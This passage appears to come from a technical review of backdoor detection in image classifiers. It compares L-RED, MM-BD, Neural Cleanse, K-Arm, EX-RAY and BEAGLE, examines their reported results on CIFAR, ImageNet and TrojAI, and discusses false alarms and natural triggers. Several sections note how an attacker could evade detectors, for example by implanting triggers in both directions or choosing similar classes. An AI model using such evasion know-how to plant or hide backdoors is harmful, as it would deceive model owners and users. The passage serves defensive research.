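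Early in the search, Q is small and T is large, so the weights stay nearly equal. As more pictures change label, T falls and more of the weight shifts to the classes that respond best. *L-RED* makes this shift gradual because a clean class can respond best by chance in the first steps. If that class received all the weight at once, the search would stay on it and return a large pattern.

The experiment used ten CIFAR-10 models for each kind of backdoor, with barely visible triggers. One kind of trigger covered the whole picture, and the other changed four pixels. Each method received eight clean pictures per class, except in the last row.

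| Method | Whole picture, one source: detected | Four pixels, one source: detected | Clean: false alarms | Time, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise search | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | about 480 s |
| Per-label search, equal weights | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | similar to L-RED |
| L-RED | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 529–562 s |
| L-RED, two pictures per class | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 129–136 s |

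With the same images, L-RED was slightly slower than the pairwise search, even though it ran 10 searches instead of 90. This fits the earlier count of back-propagations, because each L-RED search uses images from nine classes. L-RED's main advantage is that it needs fewer images. With only a few images of one class, a pairwise search finds small patterns for clean pairs too, while L-RED pools images from all classes and can work with two from each.

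The method may work only if the trigger also moves pictures from classes other than its source, however. Suppose a trigger in a ten-label model moves every picture of the source class and none from the other eight possible sources. The source class starts with a weight of 11%. If the pattern stays the same, the formula raises this to 16% and then to about 18%, where it settles. Q is then also about 18%, so the search has to enlarge the pattern until it moves other classes as well. If the trigger moves all the pictures of two classes, the weights keep shifting until those two classes have almost all the weight, and the search can stop.

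By the same calculation, a trigger that has no effect on the remaining classes must fully move about a fifth of the possible source classes for the weights to settle on them. That is 2 of 9 classes with ten labels and 9 of 42 with 43 labels. For the four-pixel trigger in the *L-RED* experiment, the true source class received by far the largest average weight, but two classes with heavy collateral damage also received some. The attackers in that experiment used no cover images, and a trigger confined to one class by cover images would be a harder test.

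*L-RED* reports one attack on a larger label set, CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. The scan took less than three hours, while the pairwise search would need several days. That backdoor had 15 source classes, so the result doesn't show that the method can find a single source class among 99. The published version also handles only patterns added to the picture. *L-RED* suggests that the same weights would work in a search for patches, but doesn't test this.

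### Measuring how far each label can be pushed

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give up reconstructing the trigger, and with it the need for clean pictures. For each label c, they search for the input that makes the model most certain of c, which is the one with the largest margin:

logit of c − largest logit among the other labels.

The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels, within the valid range of colours, until the margin stops growing. The resulting input doesn't have to resemble anything. The search repeats this from 30 random starting points and keeps the largest margin for each label. The defender then applies the same gamma-distribution test as in the pairwise search to the highest margin across labels, fitting the distribution here to the margins of all the other labels.

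A backdoor should enlarge the target's margin because every poisoned picture contains the same trigger, while the natural features of a class vary between pictures. The network overfits to the trigger, raising the target's logit and lowering the others more than necessary.

The paper supports this with a calculation for a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the model classifies all its training pictures with a margin of at least τ. On a clean stop sign, the logit for "stop" exceeds the one for "speed limit" by at least τ. With the sticker added, "speed limit" exceeds "stop" by at least τ. The sticker alone must therefore shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ.

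For an all-to-one backdoor, this holds against every other label. With one source class, it holds only against "stop", while the statistic requires "speed limit" to beat all the other labels at once. The calculation is therefore weaker for a label-to-label backdoor, and real networks are not linear. However, the search uses no clean pictures that could dilute a trigger's effect, and it can add the features of a stop sign to its input if the trigger depends on them.

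The experiments include five kinds of one-source backdoor on CIFAR-10, with 30 models of each kind and the source class chosen at random. The chessboard and one-pixel triggers are small additions to the image, and the other three are patches. The table compares MM-BD with three methods described above. A detection counts only if the method identifies the right target class.

| Method | Chessboard | One pixel | BadNets patch | Single-colour patch | Blended patch | Clean: false alarms |
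|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 67% | 57% | 93% | 90% | 37% | 43% |
| ABS | 27% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 80% | 7% |
| Pairwise search | 100% | 93% | 23% | 17% | 47% | 23% |
| MM-BD | 87% | 83% | 90% | 77% | 87% | 13% |

Of the four methods, only MM-BD detected most of the backdoors of every kind. The pairwise search did better on the additions it was designed to find, but missed most patches. ABS missed more than half of the backdoors with the BadNets patch, but detected 97% when the same patch affected all classes. This difference supports the concern that its ranking of neurons works less well when there is a single source class.

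Neural Cleanse's high detection rates on two of the patches seem to contradict the dilution argument. Collateral damage probably raised these rates, because the attackers used ordinary poisoning without cover images. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 43% of the clean models, even though Wang, Xiang and colleagues had chosen its alarm limit to give the best results. With so many false alarms, it will catch some backdoors by chance, but chance cannot explain a rate of 90% because the method must also identify the right label out of ten.

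On CIFAR-10, MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, compared with 50 for ABS, 308 for Neural Cleanse and 343 for the pairwise search. On CIFAR-100, MM-BD took 115 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 800. The researchers did not time a pairwise search on CIFAR-100 because they considered repeated scans of all pairs infeasible and used per-label searches instead.

They tested one-source backdoors only on CIFAR-10. They write that a single class in CIFAR-100 or GTSRB has too few pictures to poison for a successful attack. But Tang and colleagues implanted such backdoors in GTSRB models using 200 poisoned pictures, so the lack of a test on GTSRB is not evidence that models trained on it are safe from these backdoors.

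MM-BD identifies the target but gives neither the source class nor the trigger. A defender who wants to know which inputs are affected could then run pairwise searches for the suspected target alone, which takes K−1 searches instead of K(K−1). For 1,283 labels, at 14.6 seconds per search, that is 5.2 hours instead of 278 days. This would work only if MM-BD named the right target, and nobody has measured how often the combination succeeds on large label sets.

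### Work from 2025 and 2026

A method that relies on one statistic per label, such as the label's largest margin, can miss the backdoor's target label. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that ordinary class features contribute to every label's statistic, while the trigger adds only to the target's. If the features of some clean classes already produce large margins, the trigger's contribution may be too small to make the target an outlier.

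The proposed remedy suppresses the ordinary features during the search. The margins of clean labels should then drop sharply, while the target label keeps the part of its margin that comes from the trigger. This addresses missed detections but does not change the number of searches. If it works for faint one-source backdoors, it would make a quick scan of the labels more useful as a first step.

The amount of computation remains a problem for methods that reconstruct the trigger. Jindal and colleagues' 2026 method for CLIP models still runs one search per candidate label. Reese and colleagues write that trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, but that it often needs computation and careful tuning that can make it less practical for scanning many models or scanning in real time.

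## Telling an implanted trigger from a false alarm

The searches give the defender a list of trigger sizes, and the smallest trigger is the most suspicious. A clean model's list also has a smallest trigger, and a trigger can be unusually small by chance or because two classes look alike. A pairwise search produces a longer list than a per-label search, so it finds more such triggers, and false alarms are a bigger problem.

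### Why longer lists raise more false alarms

If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, Neural Cleanse's usual threshold would flag about 2.3% of clean results. Each figure in the table is this share multiplied by the number of searches, not a measurement.

| Labels | Expected false flags, per-label search | Expected false flags, pairwise search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 43 | 1 | 41 |
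| 1,000 | 23 | 23,000 |
| 1,283 | 29 | 37,000 |

If search results were independent, a clean ten-label model would have a 21% chance of at least one false flag from its ten per-label searches and an 87% chance from its 90 pairwise searches. Real results are not fully independent. For example, the searches from stop signs and from yield signs to "speed limit" both look for whatever makes the model choose "speed limit". False flags may therefore be concentrated in fewer clean models, some of which get many.

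The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful, since the clean YouTube Face model had no flagged labels. In the backdoored version, Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 clean labels. That is close to the predicted 29, but the match is probably a coincidence.

Wang and colleagues do not consider the 23 labels a practical problem. They point out that these labels really are more vulnerable than the rest, so flagging them is a useful warning, and that their repair method also patches them. That is reasonable for an owner who intends to repair the model. But an owner who wants to know which label the attacker chose gets 24 candidates, only one of them correct. A similar flag on a clean model could lead its owner to discard the model unnecessarily.

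Raising the threshold reduces false flags but can also miss the true target. Keeping the chance of any false flag at 5% over 1,283 independent, normally distributed results would require a threshold of about 3.94. That threshold would have removed all 23 false flags, but also the true target, which had an index of 3.91.

### Judging the smallest trigger

The pairwise method of Xiang and colleagues builds the number of searches into its test. Its p-value is the probability that at least one of K(K−1) clean pairs would look as suspicious as the most suspicious pair observed, according to a gamma distribution fitted without the K−1 most extreme values. An alarm at p < 0.05 requires that pair's own tail probability under the fitted curve to be below

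1 − 0.95^(1/(K(K−1))).

| Labels | Pairs | Share of values left out of the fit | Tail probability needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.00057 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 2.3% | 0.000028 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 0.00000005 |

The fit uses no values from the left-out share, so it must extrapolate from the edge of the fitted data to the alarm limit. A value at the limit is about 175 times rarer than one at that edge with ten labels, and about 19,000 times rarer with 1,000 labels.

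Whether a pair raises an alarm then depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose two curves agree on the value that one clean pair in 1,000 exceeds. If the tail falls like that of a normal distribution centred on zero, the alarm limit for 1,000 labels is 1.7 times that value. If it falls exponentially, the limit is 2.4 times that value. A pair at twice the value would raise an alarm under the normal curve but not the exponential one. Xiang and colleagues mention the exponential and inverse Gaussian distributions as alternatives to the gamma, so the defender has some choice of curve.

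On the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, the fitted tail was too heavy, which made the test cautious. The average p-value was 0.590, whereas an exact test would average 0.5. Yet the same method later wrongly flagged 80% of clean GTSRB models. A nominal error rate of 5% therefore needs to be checked on similar clean models, if the defender has any.

The test also relies on the backdoor having only one target. Two all-to-one backdoors in a ten-label model affect 18 pairs, but the fit leaves out only nine values. The other nine stay among the values treated as clean and stretch the fitted tail, which makes an alarm less likely.

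### Classes the model already confuses

Some clean pairs have small triggers because the model confuses the two labels even without a trigger. If it already labels 20% of yield signs as warning signs, a search that stops when 80% are labeled that way only has to find a trigger that flips another 60%.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this using the size of the pattern and the share of pictures that have reached the target label, both recorded after each step of the search. The curve through these points starts at zero size and zero share if the model never confuses the pair, but at a higher share if it does. The correction shifts the points to the right by the amount that lets a polynomial passing through zero fit them best. This shift estimates how large a pattern would have caused the existing confusion, and the defender adds it to the recorded size. If the search stopped at size 0.40 and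 the best shift is 0.15, the corrected size is 0.55.

The CIFAR-10 experiment could not show whether the correction prevents false alarms, because the uncorrected method raised none on the clean models. But under a strict alarm limit of 1%, the correction raised detection of four-pixel backdoors from 21 to 24 of 25 models (84% to 96%).

The correction also has a gap, which Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. Two classes can be very similar even if the model rarely confuses them, and a small pattern may then turn one into the other. If there is no initial confusion, the correction adds nothing to the recorded size.

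### Natural triggers

A natural trigger is a small pattern that moves pictures from one class to another although nobody implanted it. For example, on speed limit signs, a patch that covers the 3 with an 8 turns every "30" into an "80", for a person as well as for a model. A search that finds this patch has correctly found a working trigger, but it would be a mistake to blame an attacker for it.

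*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean, downloaded ImageNet model that labelled 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels was placed in the corner of the picture. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In a clean model from TrojAI round 2, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The trigger found for this pair resembled the target class's symbol, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS, the neuron-based scanner, reported the model as backdoored.

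Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from implanted ones. The implanted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that accepts only small triggers misses some backdoors. But when Liu and colleagues raised ABS's limit on trigger size to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

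A small clean set also makes false alarms more likely. ABS had its highest false-alarm rate in Round 4, which supplied only 2 to 5 clean pictures per class, down from 10 to 20 in the previous two rounds. With so few pictures, a search can easily find a pattern that works on all of them but on little else. This error is different from a natural trigger, and the defender can expose it with more pictures.

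Similar classes will have natural triggers in any model that separates them, so replacing the model may not help its owner. Liu and colleagues suggest that when two classes that look nothing alike have a natural trigger, the training data may contain too much of some feature, which better data could correct.

### Searching in the opposite direction

Shen and colleagues propose a check that needs only one more search per suspicious pair, in the reverse direction. If two classes look alike, a small pattern should turn either one into the other. An implanted trigger usually works in only one direction. The sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, but turning speed-limit signs into stop signs should still take a large pattern.

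K-Arm includes this comparison in the score that decides which pair to work on next:

ratio = score of (s, t) / score of (t, s).

Once both triggers have stopped shrinking, the ratio is roughly the reverse trigger's size divided by the forward trigger's size. It is 10 for a forward trigger of size 200 and a reverse trigger of size 2,000, but only 1.2 for two similar classes with triggers of sizes 250 and 300. Shen and colleagues apply the check only to label-to-label candidates because they find that natural features are rarely mistaken for an all-to-one trigger.

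They ran K-Arm with and without the check on the same TrojAI models, with pre-screening in both cases.

| TrojAI round | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 89% | 141 s, then 341 s |
| 3 | 79% | 91% | 166 s, then 291 s |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 111 s, then 204 s |

The check removed roughly half of the errors and took about twice the time. The rest of the scanner stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the check works on these models. However, the accuracy figures do not separate false alarms from missed backdoors. TrojAI's artificial signs also include many near-identical classes, so the gain may be smaller where classes differ more.

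The assumption of asymmetry can fail in two ways, both of which would make a real backdoor look natural. An attacker who knows about the check could implant a second backdoor from speed-limit signs to stop signs, so that both searches find small triggers. An attacker could also choose two classes that already look alike, so that the reverse search finds a small natural trigger.

A clean pair can also look asymmetric. Some labels may be easy to reach from other classes but hard to leave, and a natural trigger need not be the same size in both directions. The optimiser can also fail on the reverse search and return a pattern much larger than necessary. This raises the ratio, so a natural trigger looks implanted under the check.

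### Comparing features instead of sizes

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the *EX-RAY* work, separates implanted triggers from false alarms by checking whether the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes, rather than by relying on its size. For example, a stop sign differs from a speed-limit sign in its shape and lettering, so a reconstructed trigger that changes the network's response to those features is probably natural. If the trigger instead acts through a feature unrelated to either sign, somebody probably implanted it.

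The comparison uses feature maps, the arrays in a hidden layer that record where each learned feature occurs in a picture. It takes a trigger that some other scanner has found and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a late hidden layer, and record its feature maps for clean pictures of the source class and of the target class.
2. Find the smallest set of feature maps whose exchange between the two groups also exchanges their labels. The result is a feature mask with one number from 0 to 1 for each map, where 0 means no exchange and 1 means a complete one.
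3. Repeat this with clean source pictures and the same pictures carrying the trigger, which gives a second feature mask.
4. Take the smaller of the two numbers for each map and add these up. If this overlap exceeds a chosen fraction, β, of the smaller mask's total, count the trigger as natural.

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and the mask for the two classes is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8, which is 100% of the smaller total, so it counts as natural for any β below 1. A trigger with the mask (1, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.2, or 11% of the smaller total, and looks implanted.

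The exchange has to work both ways because a trigger can succeed by hiding the source's features, such as with a patch over the word "STOP", instead of adding the target's. If step 2 only looked for features that turn stop signs into speed-limit signs, it could miss the lettering, find no overlap and report a clean model as backdoored. In a comparison on polygon triggers, the two-way version was 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the one-way versions, so the two-way exchange does not account for most of the method's effect.

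With few clean pictures, the two masks may differ even though they select equivalent features. *EX-RAY* therefore also applies each mask to the other pair of picture groups. If the exchanges still produce the intended labels for more than 80% of the pictures, it classifies the trigger as natural even though the masks overlap little.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on triggers that ABS had found in the TrojAI training models. The table covers polygon triggers.

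| Round | Backdoored models detected, ABS alone | With feature comparison | Clean models wrongly flagged, ABS alone | With feature comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

In these tests, the comparison removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms but also 15% to 23% of the correct detections. Across all the tests, which also covered filter triggers and ImageNet models, the share of correct detections lost ranged from 0% to 30%. Liu and colleagues call this a small increase in missed backdoors, but an owner worried about attacks might disagree, since the number of missed polygon backdoors in round 2 rose from 22 to 78.

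Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how rare backdoors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have one and the error rates match those of round 2. ABS alone would raise about 4,000 alarms, 92 of them correct. Adding the feature comparison would reduce this to about 410 alarms, 72 of them correct. The owner would miss 20 more backdoors but have about 3,600 fewer models to investigate.

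K-Arm with the opposite-direction check reached 89% to 91% accuracy on the same three rounds, compared with 86% to 88% for ABS with feature comparison. These figures don't show which check is better, because the scanners that supply the triggers also differ. Both methods have the same two lead authors, so the results are not independent confirmation. In principle, the feature comparison has an advantage when an attacker implants a sticker in each direction, because both stickers still act through features that do not belong to the signs. Its weakness is a trigger built from natural features of the target class, a possibility that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

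### When the search returns the wrong pattern

Both checks examine the reconstructed trigger, which may not be the one the attacker implanted. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that imprecise searches often return the ordinary features of a class and miss the real trigger. In its example, Neural Cleanse was run on a face-recognition model and produced something like a face instead of the trigger.

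They attribute this to the length of training. A network usually learns its classes over many passes through the data, while an attacker can add a backdoor with brief extra training. In their account, the network therefore responds to ordinary features over a larger area of the picture than it does to the trigger, and its gradients lead an optimiser towards those features. The problem should be worst when the attacker places the trigger on top of them.

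If they are right, the feature comparison can miss a real backdoor. Suppose a model contains an implanted sticker, but the search returns a pattern made of the target's own features. The comparison would find a large overlap and classify the pair as natural. This may be one reason it discarded some correct detections in the TrojAI tests, although those results do not establish the cause.

*Isolate Trigger* tries to avoid mistaking ordinary features for a trigger in two ways. First, it pushes a picture away from its own class and records which label the model chooses next, so it doesn't have to push the picture towards each possible target label in turn. Second, it compares the suspect model's sensitivity to changes at each position with that of a model trained only on the defender's clean data. It then drops the positions where ordinary features dominate and concentrates its search for a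 trigger on the rest.

The new method found between 83% and 99% of the attacked classes in seven tests on digits, traffic signs and faces, while Neural Cleanse found between 10% and 99%. The gaps were largest for wave patterns that cover the whole picture, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. On one of the two face attacks, Neural Cleanse still found 95% of the attacked classes, even though the pattern it reconstructed looked wrong. That pattern caused misclassification 99% of the time.

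Sun and colleagues also report that more precise reconstruction correlates with better detection across six combinations of dataset and attack. Detection accuracy ranged only from 96% to 99%, and the two lowest values both came from the wave patterns, which are hard to reconstruct and hard to detect for the same reason. These results are too limited to show that precision itself improves detection.

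The method also doesn't distinguish implanted triggers from natural ones. It treats both as weaknesses to find and repair, much as Wang and colleagues treat their 23 extra labels.

### Checking a flagged pair

A defender can examine a few flagged pairs much more closely than a full scan allows. For a model with many labels, the alarm limit should first take the number of searches into account, since nobody can follow up 23,000 pairs by hand. The remaining pairs can go through four checks:

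1. Repeat the search from several random starting patterns, both for the flagged pair and for some pairs that share its source or target. A small trigger that works does not stop being real because another run misses it. But if repeated runs find equally small triggers for the comparison pairs, the flagged pair was never an outlier, and the original scan had merely searched the others badly.
2. Stamp the trigger on source pictures that the search did not use. If the success rate collapses, the pattern was fitted to a handful of pictures. Five new pictures are too few, because a pattern that works on 60% of the class would pass all five about 8% of the time. With 20 pictures, the chance is about 1 in 27,000. Natural triggers can pass this check too.
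3. Search from the target back to the source, with the same settings and the same number of restarts. A much larger reverse trigger points to an implant. Similar sizes point to a natural trigger if the two classes also look alike to a person. If they do not, similar sizes could mean that the attacker implanted both directions, and a comparison of features is worth the extra work.
4. Look at the pattern on several pictures. A beak or a digit that belongs to the target class suggests a natural trigger, and a compact shape unrelated to either class suggests an implant. An unreadable pattern settles nothing, because reconstructed triggers are usually noisy.

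If the trigger works on new pictures, the reverse trigger is large, and the pattern is unrelated to the target class, the owner should treat the model as backdoored. If the two classes look alike and small patterns flip the label in both directions, a natural trigger is the better explanation. The owner may still have to act on a natural trigger, because anyone who discovers it can use it to fool the model.

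## How well the search works on larger label sets

Published tests on models with 100 or more labels mostly cover all-to-one backdoors. The main test of label-to-label backdoors at that scale uses six backdoored models with 1,000 labels each. K-Arm, the scanner that divides its work into short turns, classified all six correctly, along with seven clean models, in about an hour per model. But 13 models is a small sample, and it is unclear from the reported times how many of the 999,000 possible label pairs K-Arm examined.

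| Test | Labels | Kind of backdoor | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, YouTube Face | 1,283 | All-to-one | 1 | 1 |
| Neural Cleanse, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | All-to-one | 2 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | All-to-one | 7 | 7 |
| Shen and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | Label-to-label | 6 | 7 |

The L-RED test on CIFAR-100 used a backdoor with 15 source classes, so it lies between the two kinds. Larger studies of one-source backdoors used smaller label sets. Tang and colleagues scanned 1,376 traffic-sign models with 43 labels each, and the one-source tests of UMD, L-RED and MM-BD used models with ten labels.

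### K-Arm on ImageNet

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, usually have 1,000 labels. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on six such models with label-to-label backdoors and seven clean ones. The six backdoored models had different network designs, including VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet, and the attack poisoned their training pictures without changing the labels. A second test used seven clean models and seven VGG16 models with all-to-one backdoors, made with the same attack as Trojan Square. K-Arm raised an alarm if the smallest trigger had a size below 350, compared with a threshold of 300 for the TrojAI models.

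| Method | Label-to-label: accuracy | Time per model | All-to-one: accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | did not finish | over 1,000,000 s | 71% | 221,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 54% | 171,000 s | 64% | 43,000 s |
| ABS | 100% | 389,000 s | 100% | 4,900 s |
| K-Arm | 85% | 86,000 s | 88% | 19,000 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 85% | 2,000 s | 100% | 224 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and opposite-direction check | 100% | 4,000 s | not given | not given |

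With so few models, the percentages are easier to judge as counts. Pre-selection's 54% is 7 of 13, the same score a program would get by calling every model clean. K-Arm's 85% is 11 of 13, so the opposite-direction check corrected the verdict on two models. K-Arm's 88% on all-to-one backdoors must contain an error, because 12 correct out of 14 would be 86% and 13 would be 93%.

ABS also made no mistakes, but it needed four and a half days for each model in the label-to-label test, about 80 times as long as in the all-to-one test. The increase is surprising because ABS starts from neurons instead of labels. A likely explanation, given in *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), is that ABS scans each pair of labels when it looks for a label-to-label backdoor.

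ABS's perfect score may also mean that these backdoors were easy to find. In rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, ABS had classified only 62% to 79% of models correctly, even though they had far fewer labels. The number of labels largely determines how much computation a scan takes, but its accuracy can depend more on the attack and the network.

### How much 13 correct verdicts prove

A perfect score on 13 models is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If a scanner has a true accuracy of a and its verdicts are independent, it classifies all 13 models correctly with probability a¹³, which is 5% for a = 0.794.

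The same calculation gives weaker bounds for the two kinds of error, because each rests on only part of the sample:

| Result | What it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 label-to-label backdoors detected | A true detection rate of 61% |
| 7 of 7 clean models passed | A true false-alarm rate of 35% |
| 14 of 14 models correct in the all-to-one test | A true accuracy of 81% |

To put the lower bound at 95%, a scanner would have to classify 59 models without an error.

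Even these bounds assume that the tested models resemble the ones a defender will meet, and that the researchers fixed the scanner's settings before seeing the results. All six label-to-label backdoors came from one attack method. Shen and colleagues don't explain in the main text why they chose a size limit of 350 for ImageNet. They also ran three versions of K-Arm, and only one scored 100%.

### How many pairs the scans covered

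Neural Cleanse took 221,000 seconds per model in the all-to-one test, or 221 seconds for each of the 1,000 labels. At that rate, searching all 999,000 label pairs would take about seven years. Shen and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse took two weeks to scan a model for label-to-label backdoors, but also that it could not finish. Two weeks allows only 1.2 seconds per pair, so Neural Cleanse cannot have searched every pair in that time as thoroughly as it searched each label in the all-to-one test.

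Searching for one pair can be faster than searching for one label, because it uses images from a single class. But the pairwise search by Xiang and colleagues took about 8 seconds per pair even on CIFAR-10's tiny images, so 1.2 seconds per pair is probably too short for a proper search on ImageNet. The researchers probably stopped after two weeks, before the search was complete.

The times for K-Arm are similarly puzzling. Label-to-label backdoors have 999 times as many candidates as all-to-one backdoors, but K-Arm without pre-screening took only 4.5 times as long. Smaller sets of pictures explain part of the difference, but the warm-up alone should take two million turns. Fitting those turns into 86,000 seconds leaves about 0.04 seconds for each, and a turn can include up to ten passes over the pictures.

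Pre-screening cut the list from 1,000 labels to 20 in the all-to-one test, but the main text gives no such count for pairs. The rule can leave up to about 277,000 of the 999,000 pairs. The 20 all-to-one candidates took 224 seconds, or about 11 seconds each, and at that speed 2,000 seconds would be enough for about 180 pairs. Many more pairs would probably pass pre-screening, because ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog, and each should rank high on pictures of the others.

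Searches for single pairs may have taken much less time than these figures suggest, or the researchers may have limited the pairs they searched in some other way. The reported times fit either explanation, so a defender should not assume that scanning every pair in a new 1,000-label model will take an hour.

### Testing on a sample of the labels

Some researchers limit the computation an evaluation needs by searching only some of the labels. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored ImageNet model for 100 of its 1,000 labels. They always included the true target and chose the other 99 at random.

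This is a reasonable way to estimate which trigger sizes are normal for the model, since 99 random labels give a fairly good idea of the median and spread. It also makes the defender's task easier in ways that the final score does not reflect.

Unlike the researchers, a defender does not know the target label, and 100 labels chosen at random would include it only 10% of the time. A real scan therefore takes ten times as much computation as the test.

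The sample also leaves out most of the clean labels that could be mistaken for the target. Suppose ten clean labels in the full model have smaller triggers than the true target, so the target ranks eleventh. A random sample of 99 clean labels has about a 35% chance of leaving out all ten, in which case the target ranks first. The expected number of false alarms also drops to about a tenth of the number in a full scan.

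If the method misses a backdoor in such a test, that is evidence against it, because the conditions were favourable. Detecting one would be much weaker evidence about how the method performs on all 1,000 labels.

Sampling would distort a test of label-to-label backdoors even more. One hundred labels form 9,900 ordered pairs, which is 1% of the pairs in the full model. If the researchers made sure the sample included both the source and the target, their test would leave out 99% of the search time. A defender who drew 100 labels at random would include the attacked pair only 1% of the time. At 221 seconds per pair, searching even the sample would take 25 days.

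### What the TrojAI competitions add

The TrojAI competitions tested scanners on many more models, but with far fewer labels. The organisers ran each submitted program on a hidden set of models, and the program gave each model a probability of being backdoored. They scored programs by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the program gave to the correct verdict. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.69. The target was below 0.348, which Cheng and colleagues say usually corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

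K-Arm met that target in three of the first four rounds. The test sets included all-to-one and label-to-label backdoors, and some models had filter triggers.

| Round | Models in the hidden test set | K-Arm's cross-entropy | AUROC | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 288 | 0.29 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 4 | 288 | 0.33 | 0.90 | Yes |

Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that K-Arm reached the targets in all four rounds, but in their detailed results it reached them in only three, missing by a tiny margin in round 2.

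Programs had 24 hours for all the models in each of the first two rounds and 48 hours in each of the next two, or between 10 and 14 minutes per model. K-Arm took three to five minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round. K-Arm needed an hour for an ImageNet model, which would have been too long under these limits.

These results support K-Arm on small label sets. A round 2 model with 23 labels has 506 pairs, and an ImageNet model has about 2,000 times as many. The participants also knew more than a defender normally does. According to Cheng and colleagues, the organisers announced details of the attacks before each round, such as the trigger types, the range of sizes and the possible positions.

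Reese and colleagues write in the programme's final report that trigger reconstruction did especially well as the models grew larger in later phases. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the model's parameters without running the model on any input. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has example models for comparison. In large and complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become too small to stand out. This finding is about network size and does not show that reconstruction works well when there are many label pairs to search.

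One weight-analysis method in the report is relevant to large label sets because it needs no search. The method adds up each label's row of weights in the last layer. A model with an all-to-one backdoor must assign triggered pictures from every class to the target label, so that label's row tends to have an unusually large sum of positive weights. An outlier test on the K sums then points to the target. The report describes this method only for all-to-one backdoors. With a label-to-label backdoor, the model assigns triggered pictures from just one other class to the target, so the target's row should stand out much less.

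Reese and colleagues also suggest using weight analysis to pick out suspicious models and trigger reconstruction to check them. A defender would then not have to run a long search on every model. But if weight analysis works mainly for all-to-one backdoors, it will miss many of the models with label-to-label backdoors, which the pairwise search is meant to find.

The report divides reconstruction methods into three groups, each with its own limit:

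- Methods that adjust the input directly, as Neural Cleanse does, find simple triggers quickly but have trouble with complex ones.
- Methods that start from neurons can need a lot of computation in large networks.
- Methods that use the network's internal representation can handle more complex triggers but may not carry over well from one network design to another.

### The same scanners on different kinds of backdoor

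TrojAI results usually combine all-to-one and label-to-label backdoors in one score, but Cheng and colleagues scored them separately. For each kind of backdoor, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones and ran several scanners. The table gives the share of the 40 models that each scanner classified correctly. The first two columns of results are for patch triggers. Nashville and Toaster are photo filters, and WaNet warps a picture too slightly for people to notice.

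| Scanner | All-to-one | Label-to-label | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter version | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse classified 35 of the 40 models correctly when the backdoor was all-to-one, but only 21 when it was label-to-label, one more than guessing would get on average. Both sets of patches came from the same competition, so this is further evidence that a per-label search fails because of the single source class. ABS lost much less accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues say it succeeded on both kinds because it scans each pair.

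BEAGLE did best on every kind of backdoor, but it starts with more information, a few triggered inputs from earlier attacks on other models (ten per attack in these experiments). It separates each input into a clean picture and a trigger, groups the triggers by type, and builds a scanner for each type. The scanners can then examine new models without any triggered inputs. This suits a security firm that has seen similar attacks before but doesn't help a defender who faces a new kind.

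Triggers from earlier attacks can improve the search, but the defender still has to search for a trigger in each new model. When Cheng and colleagues stamped the earlier triggers directly on pictures for the new models, they classified 60% of the models correctly for all-to-one patches and 55% for label-to-label patches.

### Language models with a fixed list of answers

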